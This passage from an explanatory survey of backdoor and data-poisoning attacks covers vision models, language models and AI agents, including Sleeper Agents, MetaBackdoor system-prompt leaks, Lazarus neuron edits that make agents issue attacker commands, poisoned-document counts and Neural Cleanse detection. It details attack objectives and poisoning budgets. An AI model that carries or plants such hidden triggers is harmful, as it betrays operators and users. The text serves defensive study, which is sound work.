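The trigger lowered accuracy by 13.3 points in the network with the ordinary backdoor and by 2.5 points in the honest one. The average drop of 25% given in the *BadNets* abstract matches a strengthened version, in which Gu and colleagues increased the weights leading to the units that responded to the trigger. That figure compares accuracy on triggered signs in the honest network, 70.2%, with accuracy in the strengthened one, 45.1%. Strengthening the backdoor also lowered clean accuracy, so the attacker still faced a trade-off. In all three cases the user left the convolutional layers unchanged, and those layers contained the units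 that detected the trigger. The experiment doesn't show whether the backdoor would have survived if the user had retrained the whole network.

In the language-model attacks by Kurita and colleagues, the victim fine-tuned the poisoned model for sentiment classification, toxicity detection or spam detection. In most sentiment settings, the fine-tuned model gave nearly all triggered texts the attacker's label, even when the poisoning method didn't account for the later fine-tuning. Two methods that did account for it helped mainly by preserving more accuracy on clean text. They worked for sentiment even when the attacker didn't know which dataset the victim would use.

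The other tasks were harder. For toxicity, one of the two methods succeeded on 100% of triggered texts when the attacker had the victim's data, but on 80.4% and 87.1% when the attacker used other datasets. For spam, ordinary poisoning damaged clean performance, and the method that preserved it didn't produce a strong backdoor. Access to suitable data therefore matters more when someone else will finish the training, though how much more depends on the task.

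For large language models, the best-known early result is "Sleeper Agents" (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a sleeper agent is a model whose malicious behaviour stays dormant until a trigger appears. Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors by fine-tuning, and several kinds of safety training failed to remove them. The linear example suggests one possible reason, which is that safety training has little direct effect on what the model does when the trigger appears if the training data rarely includes that trigger.

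Later work also found that backdoors can survive further training, though sometimes only partly. Hu and colleagues reported in 2026 that poisoned pre-training data could give AI agents a backdoor for running commands, and that the backdoor survived later training on clean data. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to reveal its system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions, whenever the input exceeded a certain length. In the original tests, the model did this every time the input was at least a few tokens over the limit. After fine-tuning on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic, the success rate fell to about 40%.

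The attacker in *MetaBackdoor* could only supply data, and the ordinary training loss did not protect the backdoor against later fine-tuning. A 40% success rate after fine-tuning is therefore more striking than it would be for an attack designed to last. It may also be enough, because a secret needs to leak only once. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in three would be 78%. The user would have little reason to suspect a backdoor, since the fine-tuned model classified 91.55% of news articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one that started clean. But the experiment covers only one backdoor and one later task. News classification involves little training on the kind of response that the backdoor changes, so fine-tuning on ordinary conversations might remove more of the backdoor.

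### A frozen model with a learned prompt

A victim can also adapt a model without changing its weights. In visual prompt learning, the user keeps the model frozen and learns a border of pixels, called a prompt, that steers the model towards a new task when placed around each image. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied a malicious supplier who wants the backdoor to work only after the victim has learned such a prompt. *BadBone* shows how an attacker can plan for an adaptation the victim hasn't made yet, but it provides no evidence that backdoors survive fine-tuning, because the victim doesn't change the attacker's weights.

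If w*(θ) is the prompt that a victim would learn for a model with parameters θ, the attacker's problem is

minimise over θ: poisoning loss( θ, w*(θ) )

Yang and colleagues write the two levels the other way round, with prompt learning as the outer problem, which taken literally would mean that the prompt anticipates the attack. In practice, they alternate between learning a prompt with the model fixed and training the model with the prompt fixed. Each time they train the model, they ignore how the victim's prompt would change in response, so the method only approximates the bilevel problem. Still, a ResNet-18 model reached 79.72% attack success after one round. They stopped after two rounds because further rounds improved accuracy on the victim's task but slightly reduced it on the original one.

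The poisoning loss has three terms: a backdoor term, a clean term for the victim's task and another clean term for the task on which the model was first trained. Yang and colleagues removed terms to see what each one contributed, with CIFAR-10 as the victim's task and ImageNet as the original one:

| Terms in the loss | Accuracy on the victim's task | Accuracy on the original task |
|---|---|---|
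| No attack | 54.10% | 69.76% |
| Backdoor term only | 10.48% | 3.13% |
| Backdoor term and original task | 10.50% | 66.54% |
| Backdoor term and victim's task | 86.02% | 5.78% |
| All three, with half weight on each clean term | 87.10% | 65.67% |

With the backdoor term alone, attack success was 100%. But a model could achieve this by giving every input the target label, which would result in about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 because it has ten equal classes. (A second table in the paper gives accuracy on the original task as 0.10% instead of 3.13%.) With all three terms, attack success was 98.82%. Including a clean term for one task did almost nothing to preserve accuracy on the other, so an attacker needs a clean term for every task that the victim might test.

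The large improvement on the victim's task came from the attacker's training, which included 5,000 clean images of that task. That improvement could make the backdoored model more attractive than a clean one. A drop in performance on the original task is a better warning sign. A backdoored ResNet-50 scored 72.03% on ImageNet, compared with 76.15% for the original, so a user who knew the published figure could notice the difference.

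Yang and colleagues also tested the trigger on the original task without a prompt. The backdoored ResNet-50 put 0.10% of triggered images in the target class, the rate expected by chance with 1,000 classes. This supports their claim that the trigger does nothing by itself. However, they also report that this model and the clean one both mislabelled 24.16% of triggered images. That is hard to reconcile with the backdoored model's 72.03% accuracy on images without the trigger, an error rate of about 28%.

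The attacker needs data similar to the victim's, but not the victim's own data. When Yang and colleagues prepared the attack with STL-10, another set of photographs of animals and vehicles, 97.64% of triggered CIFAR-10 images received the target label, and clean accuracy matched that of a model trained without the attack. With photographs of faces instead, attack success was 79.26%, but clean accuracy was only 11.50%, so any user would have rejected the model.

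According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, nobody has recorded this attack in a deployed system. The attack requires the victim to use prompt learning and to follow the supplier's scheme for matching the old classes to the new ones. Since the backdoor becomes active only after the victim has adapted the model, users should test the adapted model as well as the downloaded file.

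### Editing a finished model

An attacker who can change the weights of a finished model may not need to run the training. Gu and colleagues allowed for this by letting the attacker set parameters by hand, while Guo and colleagues mention it as a less common scenario and leave it out of their survey. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method called Lazarus, which alters fewer than ten rarely active neurons in a language model so that a trigger makes an AI agent issue a command the attacker chose.

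The attacker in this work can modify the stored weights before deployment but cannot control the agent's software, its system prompt or the computer it runs on. The attacker wants the command to appear when the trigger does and never otherwise, and wants the model's ordinary behaviour to stay the same. These aims correspond closely to the two terms of J. The main difference is that Zeng and colleagues compare ordinary behaviour with the predictions of the original, untampered model, whereas J uses correct answers. They measure the difference with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities become more different.

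| Model | Neurons edited | Examples used | Attack success | KL divergence on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0.0180 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0.0024 |

The command never appeared in the tests on ordinary inputs. If there were N independent tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/N, so an agent that takes thousands of steps might still produce it. The attack succeeded much less often on Qwen3.6-27B, particularly with few examples, although the abstract describes that model as "equally vulnerable".

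Zeng and colleagues say that the method needs no model training, and it doesn't train the model as a whole. One version calculates the new weights directly by solving linear equations. The version used for the figures in the table then refines the edited weights with a few hundred gradient steps, which are still a form of training, although they change only a tiny part of the model.

J is therefore better understood as a description of the result than as a procedure. Anyone with the right clean and triggered inputs can calculate it for any set of parameters, whether those parameters came from poisoned data, altered code, an averaged update or a direct edit. A defence that looks for traces of one procedure can miss the others. For example, inspecting the training data and code won't reveal a later edit to the parameters.

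The edit does leave traces in the weights. Fine-tuning usually changes many weights, while Lazarus makes large changes to a few groups of them. Zeng and colleagues had AI agents build a detector that works without a copy of the original model. It flagged 91.4% of edited models and 9.7% of unedited ones. If one in every 1,000 models in a public collection had such a backdoor, a scan of 100,000 models would correctly flag about 91 and wrongly flag about 9,690. Fewer than 1% of the flagged models would have the backdoor, so they would need further testing.

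In Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers behind Lazarus, says that reliable detection requires comparing a model with its original weights. He says this requires a record of where the model came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Microsoft recommends this comparison before deployment and after every update. It had not seen anyone use the backdoor technique in a real attack.

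Zeng and colleagues warn that an employee with access to the weights could edit a model before its developer releases it. If the developer made the reference copy after the edit, comparing the model's weights with that copy would not reveal the change. Developers therefore need to record the weights as soon as training ends and control who can change them from then on.

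## Attackers who can only supply data

Comparing a model with its original weights can expose a later edit, but not a backdoor that the developer unknowingly trained in. A data-only attacker adds or alters some of the training examples and has no other influence. The victim then chooses the model, the loss, the settings and the stopping point, so the attacker again faces a bilevel problem:

minimise over P: J( θ*(P) ), where θ*(P) minimises the victim's average loss on D ∪ P

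Here D is the clean data and P is the poisoned set. A data-only attacker can choose only P, and has to predict how it will affect the model the victim trains. Unlike the supplier of a pre-trained model, this attacker can't choose where the victim's training starts.

*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2019) writes backdoor attacks in this form. The outer loss adds the losses on n ordinary validation images with correct labels to the losses on m triggered ones with the target label, so it is the joint loss with λ = m/n. The inner problem is ordinary training on the clean and poisoned images together. The two levels can weight the clean and triggered losses very differently. If the attacker validates on equal numbers of clean and triggered images, λ is 1 in the outer loss, but if 1% of the victim's training set is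 poisoned, λ is about 0.01 in the inner loss.

Li, Xue and colleagues consider a dishonest training service, which has more control than the formula requires. But they assume that the attacker can inject only a small fraction of poisoned examples, and the attacker applies their methods while preparing the data.

The linear example from earlier is simple enough for an exact solution. Suppose the attacker may poison 5% of the training set and can choose only the training strength s of the trigger. For each s, the victim's training produces the components θ_μ and θ_v already calculated. At any fixed test strength, attack success depends on the model only through the ratio

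θ_v/θ_μ = 0.1575s / (1.125 + 0.0475s²)

and rises with it. The ratio is largest at s ≈ 4.87, slightly below the strength at which θ_v itself peaks, and attack success and clean accuracy are almost the same as at that peak. Clean accuracy falls as the ratio rises, so an attacker who also cared about clean accuracy would settle for a smaller ratio.

Deep networks have no such formula. To learn how a change in one poisoned image affects the trained model, the attacker would have to trace the change through every step of the victim's training. Attackers therefore either approximate the inner problem or avoid solving it.

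### Dirty labels

An attacker who can only supply data can use dirty-label poisoning, in which triggered inputs carry the target label instead of the correct one. Anyone who trains on this data in the ordinary way minimises J without knowing it. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the victim's network, because whatever the victim does to fit the training data also serves the attacker. If one model can minimise both the clean and the triggered loss, the ideal solution is the same even if the attacker's λ differs from the victim's.

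The two objectives are the same only if the victim trains on the data as supplied and minimises the plain average loss. Several ordinary practices can make them differ.

Filtering can reduce φ, the fraction of training examples that are poisoned. Suppose 500 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, and a filter removes 90% of those and 5% of the clean ones. The victim then trains on 9,025 clean examples and 50 poisoned ones, so φ drops from 5% to 0.55%. Whether a filter can recognise poisoned examples depends on what the defender may assume about them.

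Many trainers crop or flip images at random to add variety, and this augmentation can change or remove the trigger. If φ is 0.05 and cropping cuts off a corner trigger in 20% of the poisoned views, the clean term has a weight of 0.95 in the loss and the backdoor term has a weight of 0.04. The remaining 0.01 falls on images with a wrong label and no trigger, which only add noise to the ordinary task.

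Regularisation adds a penalty that J leaves out. In the linear example, the penalty on large parameters also applied to the trigger component, and the trainer in Manoj and Blum's example could cap the length of the weight vector so that no permitted model would fit the poisoned data. Early stopping matters because parts of the network that respond only to the trigger learn at a speed proportional to φ. After the filtering above, they would initially learn about nine times more slowly, and the victim might stop training before they had learned much.

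A small φ has an advantage for the attacker, though. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, write the victim's loss as (1−ε) times the clean loss plus ε times the poison loss, which has the same form as J, and ask how quickly clean performance suffers as ε grows. Let θ₀ minimise the clean loss, and suppose that the loss is smooth and curves upwards in every direction from there. Adding the poison moves the minimum by

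θ_ε − θ₀ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g

where H describes the curvature of the clean loss and g is the poison gradient at θ₀. (The clean gradient is zero there.) The parameters move in proportion to ε. But the clean loss is flat at its own minimum, so a small move costs almost nothing, and the damage grows with ε². Cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 10 would cut the damage by a factor of 100.

The language models that Halder and colleagues trained didn't follow this rule. The damage grew as a non-integer power of ε that changed with model size and training time. They explain this with a regression model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the signal. A tail parameter sets how extreme those examples are. At a plausible value of 3, the exponent is 0.6 when the number of features is comparable to the number of examples and 1.33 when data are ample. A tenfold cut in the poison would reduce the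 damage by a factor of only 4 or 22, respectively. Their experiments measured general language quality and not whether any backdoor succeeded, so they apply only to the clean term.

### Clean labels

A person checking data with dirty labels may notice a stop sign labelled "speed limit". Clean-label poisoning avoids this by leaving the labels correct. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Checkerboard* that this makes the data harder to audit but also makes the trigger harder to learn, because the trigger has to compete with the natural features of the target class.

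In a clean-label attack, as with the triggered cats and dogs earlier, no training example pairs the test-time trigger with a wrong label. The attacker therefore can't rely on the victim's training to minimise J, and needs some other reason to expect that training on correctly labelled images will lower the backdoor term.

### Surrogates and gradient matching

Souri, Fowl and colleagues found one such reason in the gradients in *Sleeper Agent* (2022), which is unrelated to the similarly named language-model study "Sleeper Agents". Their attacker slightly changes a small number of images and releases them online. The victim collects them and trains a network from scratch. At test time, the attacker adds a small, colourful patch to an image from one class, the source class, and wants the network to assign the image to another class. The patch never appears in the training data.

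Their outer loss has no clean term, only the backdoor term, measured on patched images from the source class. They limit the attacker instead. The attacker can alter at most a fixed number of images, can't change any pixel by more than a set amount, usually 16/255, and must leave the labels correct. These limits mostly preserve clean accuracy, as a clean term would. With 1% of CIFAR-10 altered, a ResNet-18's clean accuracy was 92.16%, against 92.31% without poisoning. On ImageNet, with only 0.05% altered, it was 67.84% against 69.76%, and for another architecture, MobileNetV2, 68.60% against 71.88%. The ImageNet figures without poisoning are reported with no measure of spread, so some of the gap may reflect differences in training. Still, drops of about two and three points suggest that the limits don't always replace a clean term.

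The attacker can't see the victim's network, so they train a surrogate, a network of their own that stands in for it. On the surrogate they can calculate two gradients: the gradient g_train of the ordinary loss on the altered images, and the gradient g_backdoor of the backdoor term. They then adjust the images to reduce

1 − cos( g_train, g_backdoor )

which is zero when the two gradients point the same way. A training step of size s against g_train changes the backdoor loss by about −s times the product g_train · g_backdoor. Suppose g_backdoor is (0, 2). If g_train is (1, 0), the product is zero and the step does nothing for the attacker. If slight changes to the images turn g_train into (0.8, 0.6), the product is 1.2, and a step of size 0.01 lowers the backdoor loss by 0.012. The victim is still training on correctly labelled images, but the parameters move partly as they would if the victim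 were training on patched images with the wrong label.

The cosine compares the gradients' directions and ignores their sizes. An image that the network already fits has a very small gradient and will hardly move the parameters, so Souri and colleagues chose the images with the largest gradients. They also periodically retrained the surrogate on the altered images, because the victim's network will be trained on poisoned data. Attack success on CIFAR-10 was 34% with neither refinement, 63% with image selection alone, 59% with retraining alone, and 85% with both.

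How well the surrogate resembles the victim's network matters a good deal. The table gives average attack success with 1% of CIFAR-10 altered:

| Attacker's surrogates | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| One network with the victim's architecture | 78% |
| One ResNet-18, when the victim uses something else | 30% |
| Four networks, none with the victim's architecture | 54% |
| Six networks, some with the victim's architecture | 73% |

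The table probably understates what a group of surrogates can do, because only the single surrogates were retrained. Success also varied between pairs of classes, from nearly every patched image to only a few, according to Souri and colleagues.

At the same 1% budget, two earlier clean-label attacks averaged about 4% success, compared with 80% for Sleeper Agent. The comparison puts the older methods at a disadvantage, because one was designed for victims who keep a known pre-trained model fixed, and the other used visible changes that Souri and colleagues had to fade to meet the pixel limit. Still, it shows that two attackers with the same φ can have very different chances of success.

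Tests of defences on the same attack show what it costs the victim to separate the two objectives:

| Victim's precaution | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 92.2% |
| Filtering by spectral signatures | 37.2% | 89.9% |
| Filtering by activation clustering | 15.2% | 72.4% |
| Differentially private training | 13.1% | 70.0% |
| Mixup augmentation | 69.8% | 91.3% |

Both filters look for images that produce unusual activity inside the network. Private training limits how much any one example can change the model, and mixup blends pairs of training images. Souri and colleagues conclude that the defences either don't reliably stop the attack or reduce accuracy too much. That is clearly true of the two that lowered accuracy by about 20 points. But spectral signatures more than halved attack success while lowering accuracy by a little over two points, which some users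 might accept as one precaution among several.

### A trigger chosen without a surrogate

Four years later, Yang, Huang and colleagues described a weaker attacker who often does better. The victim assembles a dataset from several outside sources. The attacker can alter a limited number of target-class images but can't change the training procedure, architecture or optimiser. The attacker chooses the trigger before seeing any training data, knowing only that the task involves natural images, and uses no surrogate. They need target-class images only afterwards, to add the trigger to them.

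Unlike Sleeper Agent, Checkerboard puts the trigger itself in the training images. The trigger is faint and the images are correctly labeled. Checkerboard's design uses a principle that also appeared in the linear model, that a shift stands out most in a direction where ordinary inputs vary least. The theory of Yang, Huang and colleagues covers only which pattern stands out. Whether the victim's network will learn to associate that pattern with the target label is the inner problem, which they leave to experiment.

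Yang, Huang and colleagues achieved up to 95.72% attack success on CIFAR-10 by poisoning 20 of 50,000 images, using a trigger that changed pixels by at most 10/255. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, 520 poisoned images and a limit of 16/255 produced more than 83% attack success without reducing clean accuracy. They also tested 19 defences and report that none consistently removed the backdoor without making the model substantially less useful.

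Checkerboard poisons only images of the target class, so it poisons a much larger share of that class than of the whole training set. In CIFAR-10, 20 poisoned images are 0.04% of the training set and 0.4% of the target class. In the ImageNet subset, 520 poisoned images are 0.4% of the training set and about 40% of the target class, assuming that the classes are equal in size. An outsider might well manage to plant 20 images, but supplying two-fifths of a class would take much more access. Yang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the share of the target class the attack needs varies between datasets.

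### Counting poisoned documents

Researchers have usually measured an attacker's strength by φ, the fraction of the training data the attacker can poison. By this measure, larger language models seem harder to attack, because they train on more text and a fixed fraction of it becomes an enormous number of documents that few attackers could supply.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents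 into the text at random positions. With three random seeds for each combination, this made 72 models.

The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues judged success by the rise in perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is, and treated a rise of more than 50 as a clear sign of degraded text. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. This more than 20-fold difference had no clear effect on the result.

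A model that reads its data once takes the same number of steps on 250 poisoned documents whether there are thousands or millions of clean documents between them. The largest model therefore gets as much training on the backdoor as the smaller ones, even though the backdoor term has far less weight in its joint loss. The backdoor's success depends on whether the clean steps undo the effect of the poisoned ones.

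A simple calculation shows both possibilities. Suppose each poisoned step closes 1% of the remaining gap between the model's response to the trigger and the response the attacker wants. The table shows how much of the gap 250 poisoned steps close:

| Clean steps per poisoned step | Clean steps have no effect on the trigger response | Each clean step removes 0.001% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92% | 85% |
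| 10,000 | 92% | 10% |

In the first column only the count matters, as in the linear model when ordinary inputs don't vary along the trigger direction. In the second column dilution matters a great deal, although each clean step has almost no effect by itself. The results of Souly and colleagues resemble the first column, at least for a rare trigger and over the range they tested.

A second set of experiments supports this reading but also shows its limits. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to teach it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and attack success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model saw. Packing many poisoned examples into one batch made each of them less effective, perhaps because the model needs enough separate training steps as well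 as enough data. When they continued training on clean text alone, attack success slowly declined, so clean steps had some effect. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they had only three cases and drew no general rule.

### The same question in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined attack success. They got the same result with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The models still behaved normally without the trigger or with phrases that resembled it.

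The extra clean data in this experiment consisted of harmless instructions. The number of harmful requests with refusals, which are the clean examples most like the poisoned ones, always equalled the number of poisoned examples. The experiment therefore shows that large amounts of unrelated data don't dilute the backdoor, but it didn't test what would happen if a developer added 100 times as many refusals.

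*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a similar pattern in separate tests on Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The poisoned examples taught the model to answer "Sure" to requests with a trigger word. The rate of such answers rose sharply to nearly 100% as the number of poisoned examples increased from 20 to 50, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. However, only 60–80% of triggered requests led to harmful content. The filter in the earlier illustration removed 90% of the poisoned examples but also left 50, so a filter that removes most of the poison may still leave enough for the attack to work.

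### Harder behaviours

Producing gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to teach a model. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pre-training. They say that more complex behaviours might need more data and that they hadn't tested whether the backdoor would survive realistic later training.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pre-training text, then trained each model on clean data in three further stages to turn it into an agent that issues computer commands. They counted a prompt as a success if the attacker's command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was 0.0% in all five runs, which covered models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, so 250 documents are evidently not always enough.

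Their other results don't fit a fixed count either. The table compares runs with 50,000 poisoned documents and a rare trigger, after all the later training:

| Model size | Pre-training text | Poisoned share | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 0.01% | 0.8% |

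The count is the same in every row and the share falls steadily, but success neither stays constant nor falls steadily. Each row is a single run, and results can vary a lot between runs. When Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the text for the 4-billion-parameter model three times, success ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, so the high success in the middle row may be due to chance.

Their best-supported finding is that the attack succeeded more often on larger models. They trained all three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poisoned, so the number and share of poisoned documents were the same for each. With a trigger made of ordinary text that could occur in a user's own request, average success was 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% from the smallest model to the largest. The largest model's success was already 92.0% after the first stage of later training, so the remaining stages did not weaken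 the backdoor. But 0.1% was roughly 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish attack.

Whether an attacker can supply that many depends on how much planted text reaches the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a web page has a 0.13% chance of getting through developers' collection and filtering. At that rate, an attacker would have to plant text on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, which the paper describes as feasible with automation. Getting 50,000 in would take about 38 million pages. The number of documents a behaviour needs therefore matters a lot in practice, even if it doesn't grow with the size of the model.

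### When clean data strengthen the attack

Both ways of measuring the attacker assume that clean data can only weaken a backdoor or have no effect on it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which a backdoor does not form without clean data.

In their clearest example, they trained a small network on 500 images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label "7", together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network then labelled only 9.8% of new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the patch as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set, the figure rose to 60.5%. Without those images, the network could fit the poisoned examples by labelling every digit from 0 to 4 as 7, regardless of the patch. The first training set left these digits out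 of the clean term of the joint loss.

Experiments with language models showed the same effect. Clarke and colleagues had a model write lists of numbers while under an instruction to answer in German, always for a user called Michael. Fine-tuning another copy of the model on 5,000 of these poisoned lists, which contain no German, had no visible effect. After they added 100,000 lists for other users, produced without the instruction, the copy answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never in the control prompts. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the success rate was 0% when no examples were poisoned, peaked at 58.7% when 30% were, and returned to 0% when all were.

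They explain this with ridge regression, the squared loss with a penalty on large parameters used in the linear example. In a poisoned example the task and the trigger always occur together, so the data don't determine which of them should produce the attacker's output. Suppose the task's features are three times as strong as the trigger's, and their weights are a and b respectively. Fitting the poisoned examples requires 3a + b = 1. The smallest weights that do this are a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, so the trigger alone produces a tenth of the response. Adding clean examples, which contain the task without the trigger and have a target response of zero, forces a to 0 and b to 1, so the trigger produces the whole response.

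The effect requires enough poisoned examples, and clean examples that resemble them. Unrelated instructions didn't produce it. Clean examples also aren't always necessary, since one model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from 100,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones. In the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, every poisoned request came with a matching refusal, which provided the helpful kind of contrast. That may partly explain why their backdoors were so precise and why adding other data made so little difference.

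A developer who receives a suspicious batch of data might train a small model on that batch alone to check for problems. Clarke and colleagues show that this test can reveal nothing wrong even when the same batch would plant a backdoor in a model trained on the full training set. The developer should therefore train the test model on the batch together with the other data planned for training, and try the suspected trigger on tasks that the batch doesn't contain.

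## The trigger as the unknown, for attacker and defender

A defender who receives only a finished model has no known trigger to test, so they have to search for one. An attacker may also want to search, because some triggers are easier to hide or easier for a network to learn. In both searches, the trigger function T, which has been fixed so far in the joint loss J, becomes an unknown.

### An attacker who learns the trigger

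Doan, Lao and colleagues, in *LIRA* (2021), combined the choice of model and trigger in one objective. With φ as a weight that the attacker sets, it is

minimise over θ: (1−φ) · E[ ℓ( f_θ(x), y ) ] + φ · E[ ℓ( f_θ(T*(x)), η(y) ) ]

where T* minimises the second average for the current θ, subject to d( T(x), x ) ≤ ε

The distance d measures how much the trigger changes an input, and ε is the largest change the attacker allows. Although T* depends on θ, this problem is easier than the bilevel problems of attackers who supply data or pre-trained models, because those attackers have to predict someone else's training. Here the clean term doesn't contain T, and both levels reduce the same backdoor term, so the attacker can minimise J over θ and T together.

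The limit ε rules out the trivial solution described earlier, in which T replaces every input with a picture of a speed-limit sign. In the survey by Li and colleagues, the perceivable risk (the chance of detection), weighted by λ₂, serves the same purpose. Suppose a faint trigger fails on 20% of inputs and nobody notices it, while a bold one fails on 1% but people notice it 60% of the time. If the backdoor risk has a weight of 1 and clean accuracy is the same for both, the totals are 0.20 and 0.01 + 0.60λ₂. The attacker should then prefer the faint trigger when λ₂ is above about 0.32. A fixed limit is the extreme case, in which λ₂ is infinite and any change larger than ε counts as detected. (The survey's formula for this case has the inequality the wrong way round.)

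In LIRA, T adds noise that a second neural network generates separately for each image. Doan and colleagues set ε to 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 1.3 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Changes this small can still matter because their effects add up over many values. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values. If a linear classifier gives each one a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, changing them all by 0.005 in the right direction moves the score by about 1.5. A 3 by 3 white patch changes only 27 values and moves the score by at most 2.7.

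On four image datasets, the attack succeeded on 100% of triggered images when they all had the same target label, and clean accuracy was similar to that of a model trained without a backdoor. Giving either loss term a larger weight made that term converge sooner but did not change the final performance, as expected from the earlier argument about λ for inputs that a model can separate. When the target was instead the class listed after the correct one, the attack succeeded on only 59% of triggered images from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Clean accuracy there was 58%, so the model probably had to recognise the correct class before it could output the next one.

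Doan and colleagues also tested how visible the triggers were. They explained each attack to 40 people, then asked them to pick out the genuine images among 25 traffic signs with a trigger and 25 without.

| Trigger | Triggered images that people took for genuine | Genuine images that people took for triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 8.7% | 6.1% |
| Slight warping of the image | 38.6% | 17.4% |
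| LIRA | 60.8% | 40.0% |

People flagged 39.2% of the LIRA images, which is the perceivable risk if we take its definition literally. But they also flagged 40.0% of the genuine images, so they were only guessing. The perceivable risk therefore means little without the rate of false alarms.

LIRA requires more control than poisoning a dataset does. The attacker needs full access to the model during training, so that the trigger and the parameters can adapt to each other. At test time, the attacker must also run the noise generator and pass its output to the classifier with little loss of precision. The attacker could not use one printed sticker as the trigger for every sign, and rounding or compressing the image might erase the trigger.

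### Searching for a trigger in a finished model

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) solves for the trigger instead of the model parameters θ. The defender has a trained model and some correctly labelled inputs, keeps θ fixed, and searches for a small change to the inputs that makes the model give them all the same label.

The change has two parts, a pattern Δ and a mask m. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 leaves the pixel alone and 1 replaces it with the pattern:

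T(x) = (1−m) · x + m · Δ

For a candidate label c, the defender's problem is

minimise over m and Δ: E[ ℓ( f_θ(T(x)), c ) ] + μ · ‖m‖₁

where ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values and μ sets how strongly the defender favours small masks. The first part is the backdoor term of J, with c in place of the unknown target label. The second part does the work of the attacker's perceivability term. The clean term is missing because it doesn't change while θ is fixed.

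The defender solves this problem for every label and checks whether one label has an unusually small mask. Suppose the target label's mask in a CIFAR-10 model is the planted 9-pixel trigger, and the smallest masks for the other nine labels are 55, 60, 62, 68, 70, 74, 77, 83 and 90 pixels. The median of all ten sizes is 69 and the median distance from it is 8.5, which for bell-shaped data corresponds to a standard deviation of about 12.6. The target label's mask is 4.8 standard deviations below the median, while no other mask is more than 1.7 away from it. Doan and colleagues give 2 as the cut-off for Neural Cleanse's anomaly score. They write that a score below 2 indicates a backdoor, but their conclusions make sense only if a score above 2 does.

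If a planted trigger works on every input, the smallest change that produces the target label can't be larger than that trigger. The reasoning also depends on the assumption that the other labels need much larger changes, which the natural backdoors that Tao and colleagues found make doubtful. One of their natural triggers covered 0.9% of the picture, the same share as 9 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. A planted trigger can also be large. If the attacker blends a picture into the whole image at 20% opacity, the mask adds up to 205 pixels, more than any of the natural triggers in the example.

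The linear model solved earlier shows how much the defender's result depends on how the size of a change is measured. At the training strength where the backdoor was strongest, θ had a component of 0.416 along the class mean and 0.142 along the trigger direction. An average input from class −1 had a score of −0.416, so a change must raise the score by 0.416 to flip the label. If the defender measures size by ordinary (Euclidean) length, the smallest such change has length 0.95, with components of 0.90 along the class mean and 0.31 along the trigger. This change is mostly the natural difference between the classes. Its length would hardly look suspicious, since the smallest change in a model without a backdoor would have length 1.00.

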